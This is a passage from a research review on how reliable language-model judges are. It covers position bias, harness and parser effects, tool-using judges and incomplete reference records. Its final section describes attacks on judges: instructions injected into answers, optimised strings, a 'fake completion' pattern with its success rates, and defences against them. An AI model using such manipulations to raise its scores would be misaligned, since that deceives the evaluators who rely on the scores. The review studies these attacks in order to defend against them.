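Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges ran at temperature zero, with written reasoning turned off or limited where possible. For 17 of the judges, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times in both orders. They disabled response caching because it returns a stored reply when the same prompt arrives again, which would make any judge look perfectly repeatable.

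The table shows six of the 17. Repeat agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The lean is how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, in either direction.

| Judge | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Flips when order changes, MT-Bench | Flips when order changes, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |
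| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 5.7 points | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% |

An evaluator who checked only repeat agreement would have ranked Qwen 3 8B first, but it also had the largest position bias. Its verdict almost never changed when it received an identical prompt, so chance explains very little of its 18.9% flip rate.

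The flip rates are better evidence of position bias here than the lean figures, which are harder to interpret. If a judge must choose one of two answers, a flip rate of 18.9% can produce a lean of at most 9.5 points, about half the reported figure. Ties may explain the excess, because MT-Bench allows them and every tie lowers the first answer's share of wins even if the judge has no preference for either position.

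MiniMax M2.7 had almost no lean, but its verdicts flipped nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B's on MT-Bench. Its repeat agreement was the lowest of the 17, so some of these flips were probably random. Its flip rates of 18.1% and 15.6% are close to the 14.7% that Yang and colleagues found for the same model on LLMBar.

Order usually mattered more on harder questions. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, to 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. The rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both were among the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, so fewer of its comparisons may have been close for them.

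The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 moved from seventeenth to fifth. All 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences there can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement with humans makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with humans on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to the correction for chance, but that can't explain all of it. Even if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. The kappa probably includes them, in which case disagreement about ties accounts for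 much of the gap.

### Two measures of verbosity bias

The two studies seem to contradict each other on verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges and recommend that evaluators stop treating it as a leading concern in standard pairwise judging. Yang and colleagues measured 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Both studies tested MiniMax M2.7, so the choice of judges can't explain the contradiction.

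The studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the judge's verdict with the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers. Those answers also differ in quality, so a judge that rewards length could show no correlation if the longer answers tended to be worse, and an unbiased judge could show a positive correlation if they tended to be better.

Yang and colleagues instead added the same harmless padding text to answers in LLMBar, which changes their length but not their substance. This tests more directly whether extra length affects a verdict. However, they used only one padding text, and a judge might react to something about it other than its length. LLMBar's misleading pairs may also make judges easier to sway than ordinary answers would.

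Another reason to be cautious about the near-zero correlations is that they are surprising. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who also used MT-Bench's human votes, found that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that usually agrees with people should therefore favour longer answers in this dataset even if it has no bias towards length. None of the 21 judges showed this pattern, possibly because of how the study calculated the correlations. The padding test is better evidence on whether verbosity bias persists.

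### The same judge in an agent harness

To test the effect of the harness, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same items to one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, first directly through the provider's API (the interface through which programs call a hosted model) and then through an agent harness (software built to let a model carry out longer tasks). The table shows the results in that order.

| Task | Agreement on identical prompts | Agreement across wordings | Measured effect of rewording |
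|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 → 0.910 | 0.956 → 0.900 | −0.044 → −0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.998 → 0.684 | 0.792 → 0.560 | −0.206 → −0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.990 → 0.829 | 0.930 → 0.800 | −0.058 → −0.029 |
| Preference | 0.965 → 0.881 | 0.896 → 0.869 | −0.081 → −0.012 |

The last column is roughly the second number minus the first. It differs slightly for relevance and preference, where the calculation uses only one order of the answers.

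In the harness, Haiku was less stable by every measure of agreement, yet it looked less sensitive to wording. On coherence, agreement on identical prompts fell by 0.314 and agreement across wordings fell by 0.232, so the difference between them shrank.

The probability model predicts this masking effect for a noisy judge. Through the API, Haiku's scores barely varied between repeats, but they differed between the two wordings for 21% of texts. Agreement across wordings was already zero on those texts, so extra variation could only raise it and lower agreement between repeats.

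In the harness, about 12% of preference verdicts changed even when the prompt stayed the same, so the measured effect of −0.012 could mislead readers into thinking that wording hardly matters. Only the factuality result from the harness meets the 0.90 cutoff for repeat agreement that Bellibatlu and colleagues apply elsewhere.

They ruled out several technical explanations. Every reply was readable, the repeated prompts were identical, and all 102 batches they used contained the right number of labels. They had rejected and rerun one batch that came back eight labels short, because with a label missing, every later verdict would have been assigned to the wrong item.

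The cause is unclear. The harness sent Haiku items in batches of 50 and did not let the researchers set the temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues doubt that extra randomness alone is responsible, because it should have harmed factuality as much as coherence. But randomness mostly affects borderline verdicts, and a five-point coherence scale probably has more of these than a yes-or-no question about facts. A higher temperature could therefore produce the same pattern.

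Later versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus showed a similar contrast in this harness, with repeat agreement of 0.97 and 0.99 on factuality but 0.62 and 0.85 on coherence. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no direct API results for these versions, so the contrast may come from the tasks rather than the harness.

### Strict and lenient parsers

A parser can change a score even when the replies stay the same. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited the software behind eight cybersecurity benchmarks using 10 models. These benchmarks mostly score answers with fixed rules instead of a judge, but a harness also has to extract a judge's verdict from its reply.

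The largest difference between parsing rules came from RedSage-Bench. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it. The median difference among the eight models that the choice of rule affected was only 1.3 percentage points, so a parser can work well for most models and fail almost completely for one.

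Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) scored *INCLUDE-2.0*, a multiple-choice test in 91 languages, with both a strict and a lenient parser. The strict parser accepts only a letter from A to D inside an answer tag, so it gives no credit for "B." with a full stop. The lenient parser then tries other patterns in this order: a letter plus other text inside the tag, a letter on its own, a letter followed by punctuation and text, and a phrase such as "the answer is B". They added the lenient parser after looking at the models' replies.

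The strict parser partly measures whether a model follows formatting instructions, and the lenient one can record the wrong letter. For example, the lenient parser would record B for the reply "B: tempting, but the answer is C", because it looks for an opening letter before it looks for the phrase. A judge that discusses both answers before choosing one could cause the same error.

Other settings can stop a verdict from appearing. RedSage-Bench ended each reply at the first line break, so Qwen3.6 was cut off during its preliminary reasoning and scored 0%. It scored 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues let it finish and removed the reasoning before looking for an answer. Another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's provider rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the parser found a few matching letters in the error messages.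 With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness in which a language-model judge extracts and grades each answer. With this harness, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Parsing explains only part of these changes, because the harness also changed prompts, length limits and other settings. A second judge agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts, but both had the correct answer, and checking answers this way is much easier than rating quality.

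### Unreadable replies and refusals

When a parser fails, the score depends on how the harness counts the missing result. One benchmark in the audit left unreadable replies out of the total. Gemma 4 gave only two readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would have given 0.2%. The model scored 70.9% in the common harness, so neither figure measured its ability well.

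The same choice arises with judges. Inspect leaves unreadable verdicts out of the average, which is reasonable if there are few of them, but readers can check this only if the study reports the number.

Missing verdicts can also look like a position bias when a parser fails more often on one verdict than on the other. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet appeared to choose answer A in only 4.5% of the preference comparisons it completed, which looks like an extreme preference for B. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute this to the parser, which could not read 43% of the replies. Sonnet's real choices could have been evenly split only if it chose A in almost all the unreadable replies.

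A harness needs to record refusals separately from formatting errors. On JudgeSense's relevance task, which uses medical texts about COVID-19, the provider flagged a quarter of Sonnet's calls as refusals and none of Haiku's. Companies mark refusals with different codes, so a harness that recognises only one company's code will record other companies' refusals as formatting errors.

JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement but leaves refused items out of the comparison. Treating a refusal as a third kind of verdict would give a perfect consistency score to a judge that refused everything. But leaving refusals out means that judges that refuse different items are compared on different sets, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also compare judges on the items that all of them answered.

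### Fallback rules and a debate result

When a harness records a fixed answer for every reply it can't read, the order of a benchmark's answers can affect a judge's measured accuracy. Norman and colleagues found that the standard software for loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always chose A, the first answer, would be 100% accurate, and a harness that recorded A for every unreadable reply would mark all of those replies correct.

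If the correct label is always A, kappa is zero for any judge that sometimes chooses B, however accurate. A judge that chooses A in 95% of pairs, for example, has 95% agreement with the correct labels, but the agreement expected by chance is also 95%. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order within each pair, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

In the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges gave verdicts on LLMBar pairs and then exchanged rebuttals for up to three rounds. If the harness couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded A. If it couldn't read a later verdict, it kept the previous one. The harness saved the verdicts but not the replies, and it did not record when it had used a fallback.

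Accuracy rose sharply when a weak judge debated a strong one. Between the first round and the end of the debate, it rose by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B paired with GLM-5.1, and by 24.3 points, to 89.7%, for Qwen3 4B paired with GLM-5.1. Pairs from the same model family and pairs of strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

How much of this the fallback could explain depends on how many first-round replies were unreadable. Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be A or B, so the fallback's recorded A is right half the time. Suppose also that readable verdicts are 90% accurate in every round and that all replies are readable by the final round. If a share u of first-round replies is unreadable, accuracy rises by u × (0.9 − 0.5) without any judge changing its verdict. One unreadable reply in ten would add 4 points, and a gain of 24.3 points would require about 61% of first-round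 replies to be unreadable.

Parsing alone therefore probably does not explain the largest gains, though it cannot be ruled out without the missing records. It could more easily explain the small gains between strong judges, since about one unreadable reply in eight would be enough to produce a 5-point rise.

Even if parsing played no part in the large gains, they don't show that debate produces better verdicts than a strong judge working alone. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on LLMBar by itself, almost the same as the 89.7% it reached in debate with Qwen3 4B. The weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's choice. Yang and colleagues present the experiment as an argument for better records, not as evidence that debate works.

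### Records that separate the causes

The judge's raw reply is the most useful record to keep, because anyone can then apply a different parser, fallback rule or averaging method without calling the judge again. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring. Because the replies don't change, any difference in the score must come from the scoring software. A change to the prompt, temperature or length limit requires new replies, so chance variation can affect the comparison.

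The table combines the records that these studies kept or recommend with the checks they make possible.

| Possible cause of a changed score | Records to keep | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | Model name returned by the provider, date, and every verdict from both judges on the same items | How many verdicts changed, and in which direction |
| Answer order | The order shown in each call and the position of the correct answer | Flip rate when the answers swap places |
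| Chance variation | Identical repeats with caching disabled, and the temperature | Repeat agreement |
| Harness | The exact prompt, including other items in the batch, plus length limits and stop rules | Results when the same prompt goes directly to the judge |
| Parser or fallback rule | Raw replies, whether parsing succeeded, refusals, and each use of a fallback | The score under another parser or fallback rule |
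| Panel or debate | Every vote and every round's reply and verdict | Correlation between errors, and when each verdict changed |

Published documentation often leaves out these details. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The documentation didn't specify 36 of the 72 settings, and the released software contradicted it on another eight. None of the benchmarks documented its rule for when a model should stop writing, the setting that reduced Qwen3.6's score to zero.

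Bellibatlu and colleagues kept detailed logs of their harness test, but switching to the harness changed both the batching and the control of temperature, so we can't separate the two effects from the logs alone. Sending the same batches of 50 directly to the API at temperature zero would show how much of the lost agreement came from batching.

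## Comparisons of judges with and without tools or reference records

A harness can let a judge run code or search the web, or it can add a reference record or a correct answer to the prompt. The verdict then depends partly on these additions, so the same answer can receive different verdicts.

### How a tool result reaches the judge

A judge with a Python interpreter starts from the same prompt as any other judge. If a claim needs checking, it writes a short program and stops generating. The harness runs the program, adds the output to the prompt and calls the judge again. The judge can then write another program or return its verdict. Search works the same way, except that the harness adds passages from web pages instead of program output.

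*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four functions of tools. Tools can supply facts the judge lacks, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. They can pull out the relevant part of a long or visual answer, for example by searching a log or cropping an image. They can test an answer by running code or a solver. They can let the judge interact with what it is judging, for instance by operating an app to see whether it works. Most of the tool-using judges in the survey run code or searches.

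Judges cannot detect some errors without outside evidence. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home, and a chatbot replied that its retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

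The same effect appeared on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source texts. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on faulty and error-free items, so guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

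### One verdict with and without code

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to run Python. They compare one of its verdicts with one from Qwen3-8B, the model they trained it from. The judges assessed two responses to a prompt that asked for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and using the letter O at least 40 times. Response A met both requirements, while Response B had enough Os but contained some lowercase words.

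Without code, Qwen3-8B counted the Os line by line. It found one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It totaled 23 for response A, although its line counts add up to 26, and 20 for response B. It then wrote that B had more Os and chose B.

TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python to count the capital Os in each response and check whether the response was entirely in capitals. The program counted 58 Os in A and 60 in B and reported that only A was entirely in capitals, and TIR-Judge chose A.

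Running the code removed the counting errors, but the judge still had to decide what to test. A program that counted only Os would have made B look slightly better.

### Training a judge to use Python

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on about 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the code ran without errors, the judge made no more than three tool calls and the reply followed the required format. Otherwise it earned a tenth, and a wrong verdict earned nothing. On safety and general helpfulness questions, using a tool also cut the reward to a tenth, which taught the judge not to write code where it was unlikely to help.

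The table shows pairwise judging accuracy for the original model, the same model with Python but no extra training, and the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
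| Varied instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Harder programs (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| General (RewardBench) | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |

Without further training, Qwen3-8B became better at judging mathematics when given Python but worse at judging programs, the task for which running code seems most useful. Its pointwise accuracy on IFBench fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. Code execution also had mixed effects on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, raising its pairwise accuracy on IFEval from 75.0% to 84.0% but lowering it on RewardBench from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on tool calls, because Gemini sometimes kept calling tools and never finished properly.

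The last column can't show how much the tool contributed, because TIR-Judge also had extra training. On PPE Correctness, the benchmark that contains the first three tests in the table, TIR-Judge averaged 75.7%, while two trained text-only judges of similar size scored 65.4% and 66.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect much better, because those judges started from different models and learned from different data.

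Xu and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge with Python was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following tests, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the tool itself helps, and it suggests the benefit is limited to answers with something to compute.

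### Search and code under different prompts

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added tools to a judge without retraining it. A model first decides whether web search, code execution or a mathematics checker would help with each answer. The system runs the chosen tools and adds their results to the model's prompt, and the model then compares the two answers. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary judge.

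The fact-checking test used 100 pairs of long answers, with one to three factual errors inserted into one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt asking which answer was better, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools. Adding tools to that prompt raised accuracy only to 80%, a gain of about two pairs. A better prompt therefore provided most of the apparent benefit of web search, although the detailed prompt also used a different parser.

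Code execution made a larger difference on 310 pairs of solutions to competitive programming problems. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program in only 26–42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With tools, the judge with the detailed prompt improved from 38% to 72%. The correct programs came from an existing dataset, but GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, also GPT models, preferred code that resembled their own. Some of the gain may come from correcting this preference, so the gain could be smaller when one model wrote both programs.

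The effect of tools on mathematics judging depended on the test. On 483 problems from RewardMATH, tools raised accuracy from 75% to 93% with the simple prompt and from 88% to 93% with the detailed one. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, judges with tools scored only about 56%, and judges with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. Code can't correct a misunderstanding of the question, because the judge may write a program that solves the wrong problem.

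Tools also caused new errors. On simple programming questions, where GPT-4-class judges were more than 97% accurate without them, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. On general chat and safety questions, the loss was below 2 points, partly because the system fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors from these questions and found that the system had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine. In some of those nine, it fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, when the refusal was the correct choice.

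Turning on search and code execution in OpenAI's standard interface, without the steps for choosing tools and combining results, did not clearly improve accuracy on any of four datasets. It also made GPT-4o fail to follow the detailed prompt's output format more often, which left many replies unreadable. The agent harness similarly made Claude Haiku less consistent, so adding capabilities to the software around a judge can make its verdicts less reliable.

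### The cost of trusting an incomplete record

A reference record is useful to a judge only if it is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges with records that had missing entries. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a technical standard that was in force at the time in question. The standards came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs and keeps an official index of replacements. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, an email standard, in 2008, so citing RFC 2821 would be wrong in an answer about 2010 but right in an answer about 2005.

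Shah and colleagues selected 48 cases in which a new document had replaced an old one, and for each they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence that mentioned the replacement removed from the abstracts. In some conditions it also received a line from a record stating whether the cited document was in force. The study counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

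With a correct record, three judges caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. A simple program that looked up each document would also have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force".

The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught and, in brackets, how many of 48 correct answers it wrongly flagged. The correct answers cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

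| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

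Every judge caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record, and none caught an error with the record that it had missed without one. All four drops were statistically significant. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem, so a user would have had no sign that the record conflicted with the documents.

The losses remained large when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded, so a true statement can also mislead a judge. Trusting the record was somewhat reasonable, since the prompt presented it as an official lookup and gave no hint that it might be incomplete.

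Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their false alarms returned to about the level without a record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning made these three judges rely on the documents again instead of weighing them against the record case by case. Gemma recovered only five of its 13 catches.

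Judges given an incomplete record without a warning caught fewer of the 48 errors than they did with no record, from four fewer for Claude to 18 fewer for Gemini. With the warning, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude each caught slightly more errors than with no record. None of these three raised more false alarms on the updated documents, so the harm to them came from presenting the record as complete.

Shah and colleagues also tried letting judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors, so it could probably detect the conflict in many of the cases it had passed without comment. The other judges reported at most three.

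A second random deletion produced the same pattern. Gemini caught 4 errors instead of 22, for example, and Claude caught 12 instead of 19. Half of the deleted entries had also been deleted in the first test, so the two tests together cover only 36 replacements. In a pilot with a different set of deletions, Claude lost one of 11 catches. The evidence that incomplete records make judges miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence about which judge they affect most.

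### Supplying the correct answer

A reference answer can also mislead a judge when other answers are equally good. Kumar and colleagues found that references helped on questions with a single correct answer but not on news summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways. Giving the judge the original article made its complaints about summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain.

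In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how reference answers affect judges on a more structured task. Five models read workplace requests and planned which software tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Six judges, which had no tools themselves, scored the plans on four criteria, with and without the correct plan in the prompt. A program calculated reference scores by comparing each plan with the correct one, and Verma and colleagues measured how closely the judges' scores matched them.

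Across the plans of four open-weight models, giving the judge the correct plan raised agreement by an average of 3.5 percentage points for QwQ-32B. It lowered agreement by an average of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini, the effect ranged from a 7.7-point drop on a strong model's plans for easy requests to a 2.6-point rise on a weak model's plans for hard ones.

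The prompt may explain part of this pattern. The prompt without the correct plan used full marks as the default score, which suits a strong model's plans because most deserve high marks. On hard requests, where more plans contained errors, the correct plan gave the judge a better chance of finding the errors. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks on hard requests, agreement rose by 4.1–5.6 points for plans from the two weakest models, but by no more than 1 point for the others.

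Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to over-reliance on the reference, with judges penalising workable plans that differ from it. To test this, they gave judges the correct plan for a different request. Gemini's agreement on hard requests was 78.9% whether the plan was right or wrong, and 84.6% without a plan. They interpret the identical scores as confirmation, but if Gemini had compared each answer with an unrelated plan, it would have marked almost everything wrong and its agreement would have fallen much further. The result suggests that the losses came more from the presence of a reference, or some other difference between the prompts, than from the reference's content.

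### Tools for the judge and tools for the model being judged

In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) gave models ten antibody-editing tasks, each with three or four requirements that a program could check. The judges and some of the models being judged could use the same tools, which included software for predicting an antibody's structure and calculating its chemical properties. The tools could therefore affect both the models' answers and the judges' verdicts on them.

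Six judges with these tools each assessed 1,900 combinations of design and requirement. Five found every violation and raised no false alarms, excluding the 12% of cases that Claude Sonnet 5 refused. The sixth, GPT-5.6 Luna, also found every violation, but 5.4% of the violations it reported were not real. Judges with suitable tools can therefore apply measurable rules almost perfectly, but Alpman and colleagues did not test judges without the tools, so we can't tell from these results how much the tools helped.

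They did test designers without tools. When designers saw only the task, they met every requirement in 73–87% of cases without tools and in 98–100% with them. But the share of designs that beat the original antibody in simulated binding was 4.2 percentage points lower with tools, averaged over runs with and without data on earlier designs. A judge that checked only the stated requirements would have detected the improvement but not this decline.

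If an evaluator gives tools to both the judge and the model being judged, a higher score could come from better answers, different judging or both. The evaluator can isolate the effect on the judge by having it score the same saved answers with and without tools. Using one unchanged judge to score answers the model produced with and without tools shows how much the answers changed, at least on the qualities that judge can measure.

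## Tests of manipulated answers against judges of quality and correctness

Someone whose answer is being judged may want a better verdict without writing a better answer. A student might add text to an essay to influence an automated grader, or a company might shape its chatbot's replies to suit a leaderboard's judge. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a writer who controls the submitted answer but can't change the judge's instructions or weights, or see competing answers. Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this manipulation, because the text comes from the person entitled to submit it.

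Researchers have tested three broad kinds of manipulation. Prompt injection puts instructions for the judge inside the answer, sometimes in a form that human readers can't see. Optimised strings are words or symbols that a search program selects because they raise a judge's score, whether or not they mean anything. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes an extreme case, a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question and still won many comparisons. Persuasive style changes the tone, emphasis or framing of an answer but not its substance. It is the hardest kind to define, because good writing also makes an answer more convincing.

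### What RobustJudge counts as a success

Li, Xu and colleagues built RobustJudge, which tests eight defences and 15 manipulations. Eight of these manipulations apply a fixed pattern, and seven use a search. The tasks include translation, summarisation, programming, logic and mathematics. For each item, a small chat model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people confirmed that it was poor. RobustJudge then manipulated this answer and sent it to the judge, either alone or next to a good reference answer.

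In pointwise judging, a manipulation succeeds if this quantity is above zero:

adjusted change = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score out of 10) − (change in measured quality)

For translations and summaries, a program measures quality from 0 to 1 by comparing the answer with the reference. The adjustment aims to exclude cases in which the manipulation really improved the answer, but the bar for success is still low. A rise from 3 to 4 counts, even if both are failing scores. An unchanged score can also count. If the added text lowers measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45 and the judge's score stays at 3, the adjusted change is +0.05.

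In pairwise judging, each pair of answers is shown in both orders, and the success rate is the share of all these comparisons in which the judge fails to choose the reference answer. The rate includes ordinary mistakes, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have a rate of 50% without any manipulation.

The most effective manipulation combined several fixed patterns. On translation, it succeeded in 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise tests across four judges. Most of the search methods did worse, and those that relied on a model's internal workings transferred poorly to other judges. But each search had a fixed budget, so longer searches might do better.

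The pairwise rate also varied by task. Averaged over three manipulations, it was about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, 70% for news summaries and 74% for summaries of code. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that subjective criteria such as fluency make manipulation harder to detect. But judges may also make more mistakes on summaries even without manipulation, which would raise the rate too.

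### Prompt templates and judge models

A judge that resisted a manipulation under one prompt could fail almost every time under another. The table shows the pairwise success rate of one fixed pattern, fake completion, on translations. The first three prompts are commonly used, and Li, Xu and colleagues designed the fourth to resist manipulation.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
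|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Ordinary mistakes can't explain the largest figures. When the poor answer contained a different manipulation, Mistral failed to choose the reference in only 1.7% of comparisons with the Arena-Hard prompt, and Llama failed to choose it in none with the Google Vertex prompt.

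Li, Xu and colleagues designed the fourth prompt by changing the Arena-Hard prompt one component at a time and keeping the changes that best protected OpenChat on Chinese–English translations. The new prompt tells the judge to write its own translation first, compare both answers with it and explain its choice. They report that this prompt consistently beats the existing ones. It helped Qwen and Mistral considerably, but OpenChat did worse against fake completion with it than with any of the other three prompts. Evaluators therefore need to test a prompt with the judge they plan to use.

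A comparison of ten judges that gave pointwise scores under seven manipulations found no type of model that was consistently safe. On average, the manipulations succeeded about 76% of the time against general-purpose models and about as often against models trained specifically for judging. JudgeLM-13B had the lowest average success rate, 62%, but its rate ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the manipulation.

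Although GPT-5's rate was 83%, its average adjusted change was only 0.12, equivalent to 1.2 points out of 10, and some of that may come from lower measured quality rather than higher scores. The result for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, is more concerning because one manipulation produced an average adjusted change of 0.86, which is most of the scale.

### Defences and their costs

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the eight defences on translation. In the table, "normal judging kept" for a detector is the share of honest answers it accepts. For the other defences, it measures how little the defence changes the judge's scores for honest answers.

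| Defence | How it works | Manipulation still succeeds | Normal judging kept | Extra model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.7% | 100% | – |
| Re-tokenisation | Breaks the answer into unusual word fragments | 16.8% | 29.7% | None |
| Perplexity filter, by passage | Blocks answers containing improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% | One check per passage, plus one |
| Language-model detector | Asks a model whether the answer looks safe | 27.3% | 66.7% | One call |
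| Perplexity filter, whole answer | Blocks answers that are improbable overall | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two checks |
| Adapted StruQ | Separates instructions from the answer with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% | None |
| Delimiters | Marks where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% | None |
| Instructional warning | Tells the judge to beware of manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% | None |
| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% | None |

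StruQ started from a higher success rate, 66.3%, and reduced it by 6.5 percentage points. The last three defences had no clear effect. Delimiters are similar to the markers in Inspect's default template. Even a marker that an author can't forge doesn't make the judge ignore instructions inside the marked text.

Li, Xu and colleagues rank the defences by averaging the rate at which manipulation still succeeds and the loss of performance in normal judging, so a lower score is better. The language-model detector has the best score of the defences, 30.3%, but using no defence scores slightly better, 29.9%, because it does not impair the judging of honest answers.

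A detector is even harder to justify if manipulation is rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers contained a manipulation, then at the rates in the table the detector would reduce the number of successful manipulations from about six to three, but it would also block 330 of the 990 honest answers. The share of honest answers it accepted varied widely between language directions, so the share it blocks could be very different on other tasks.

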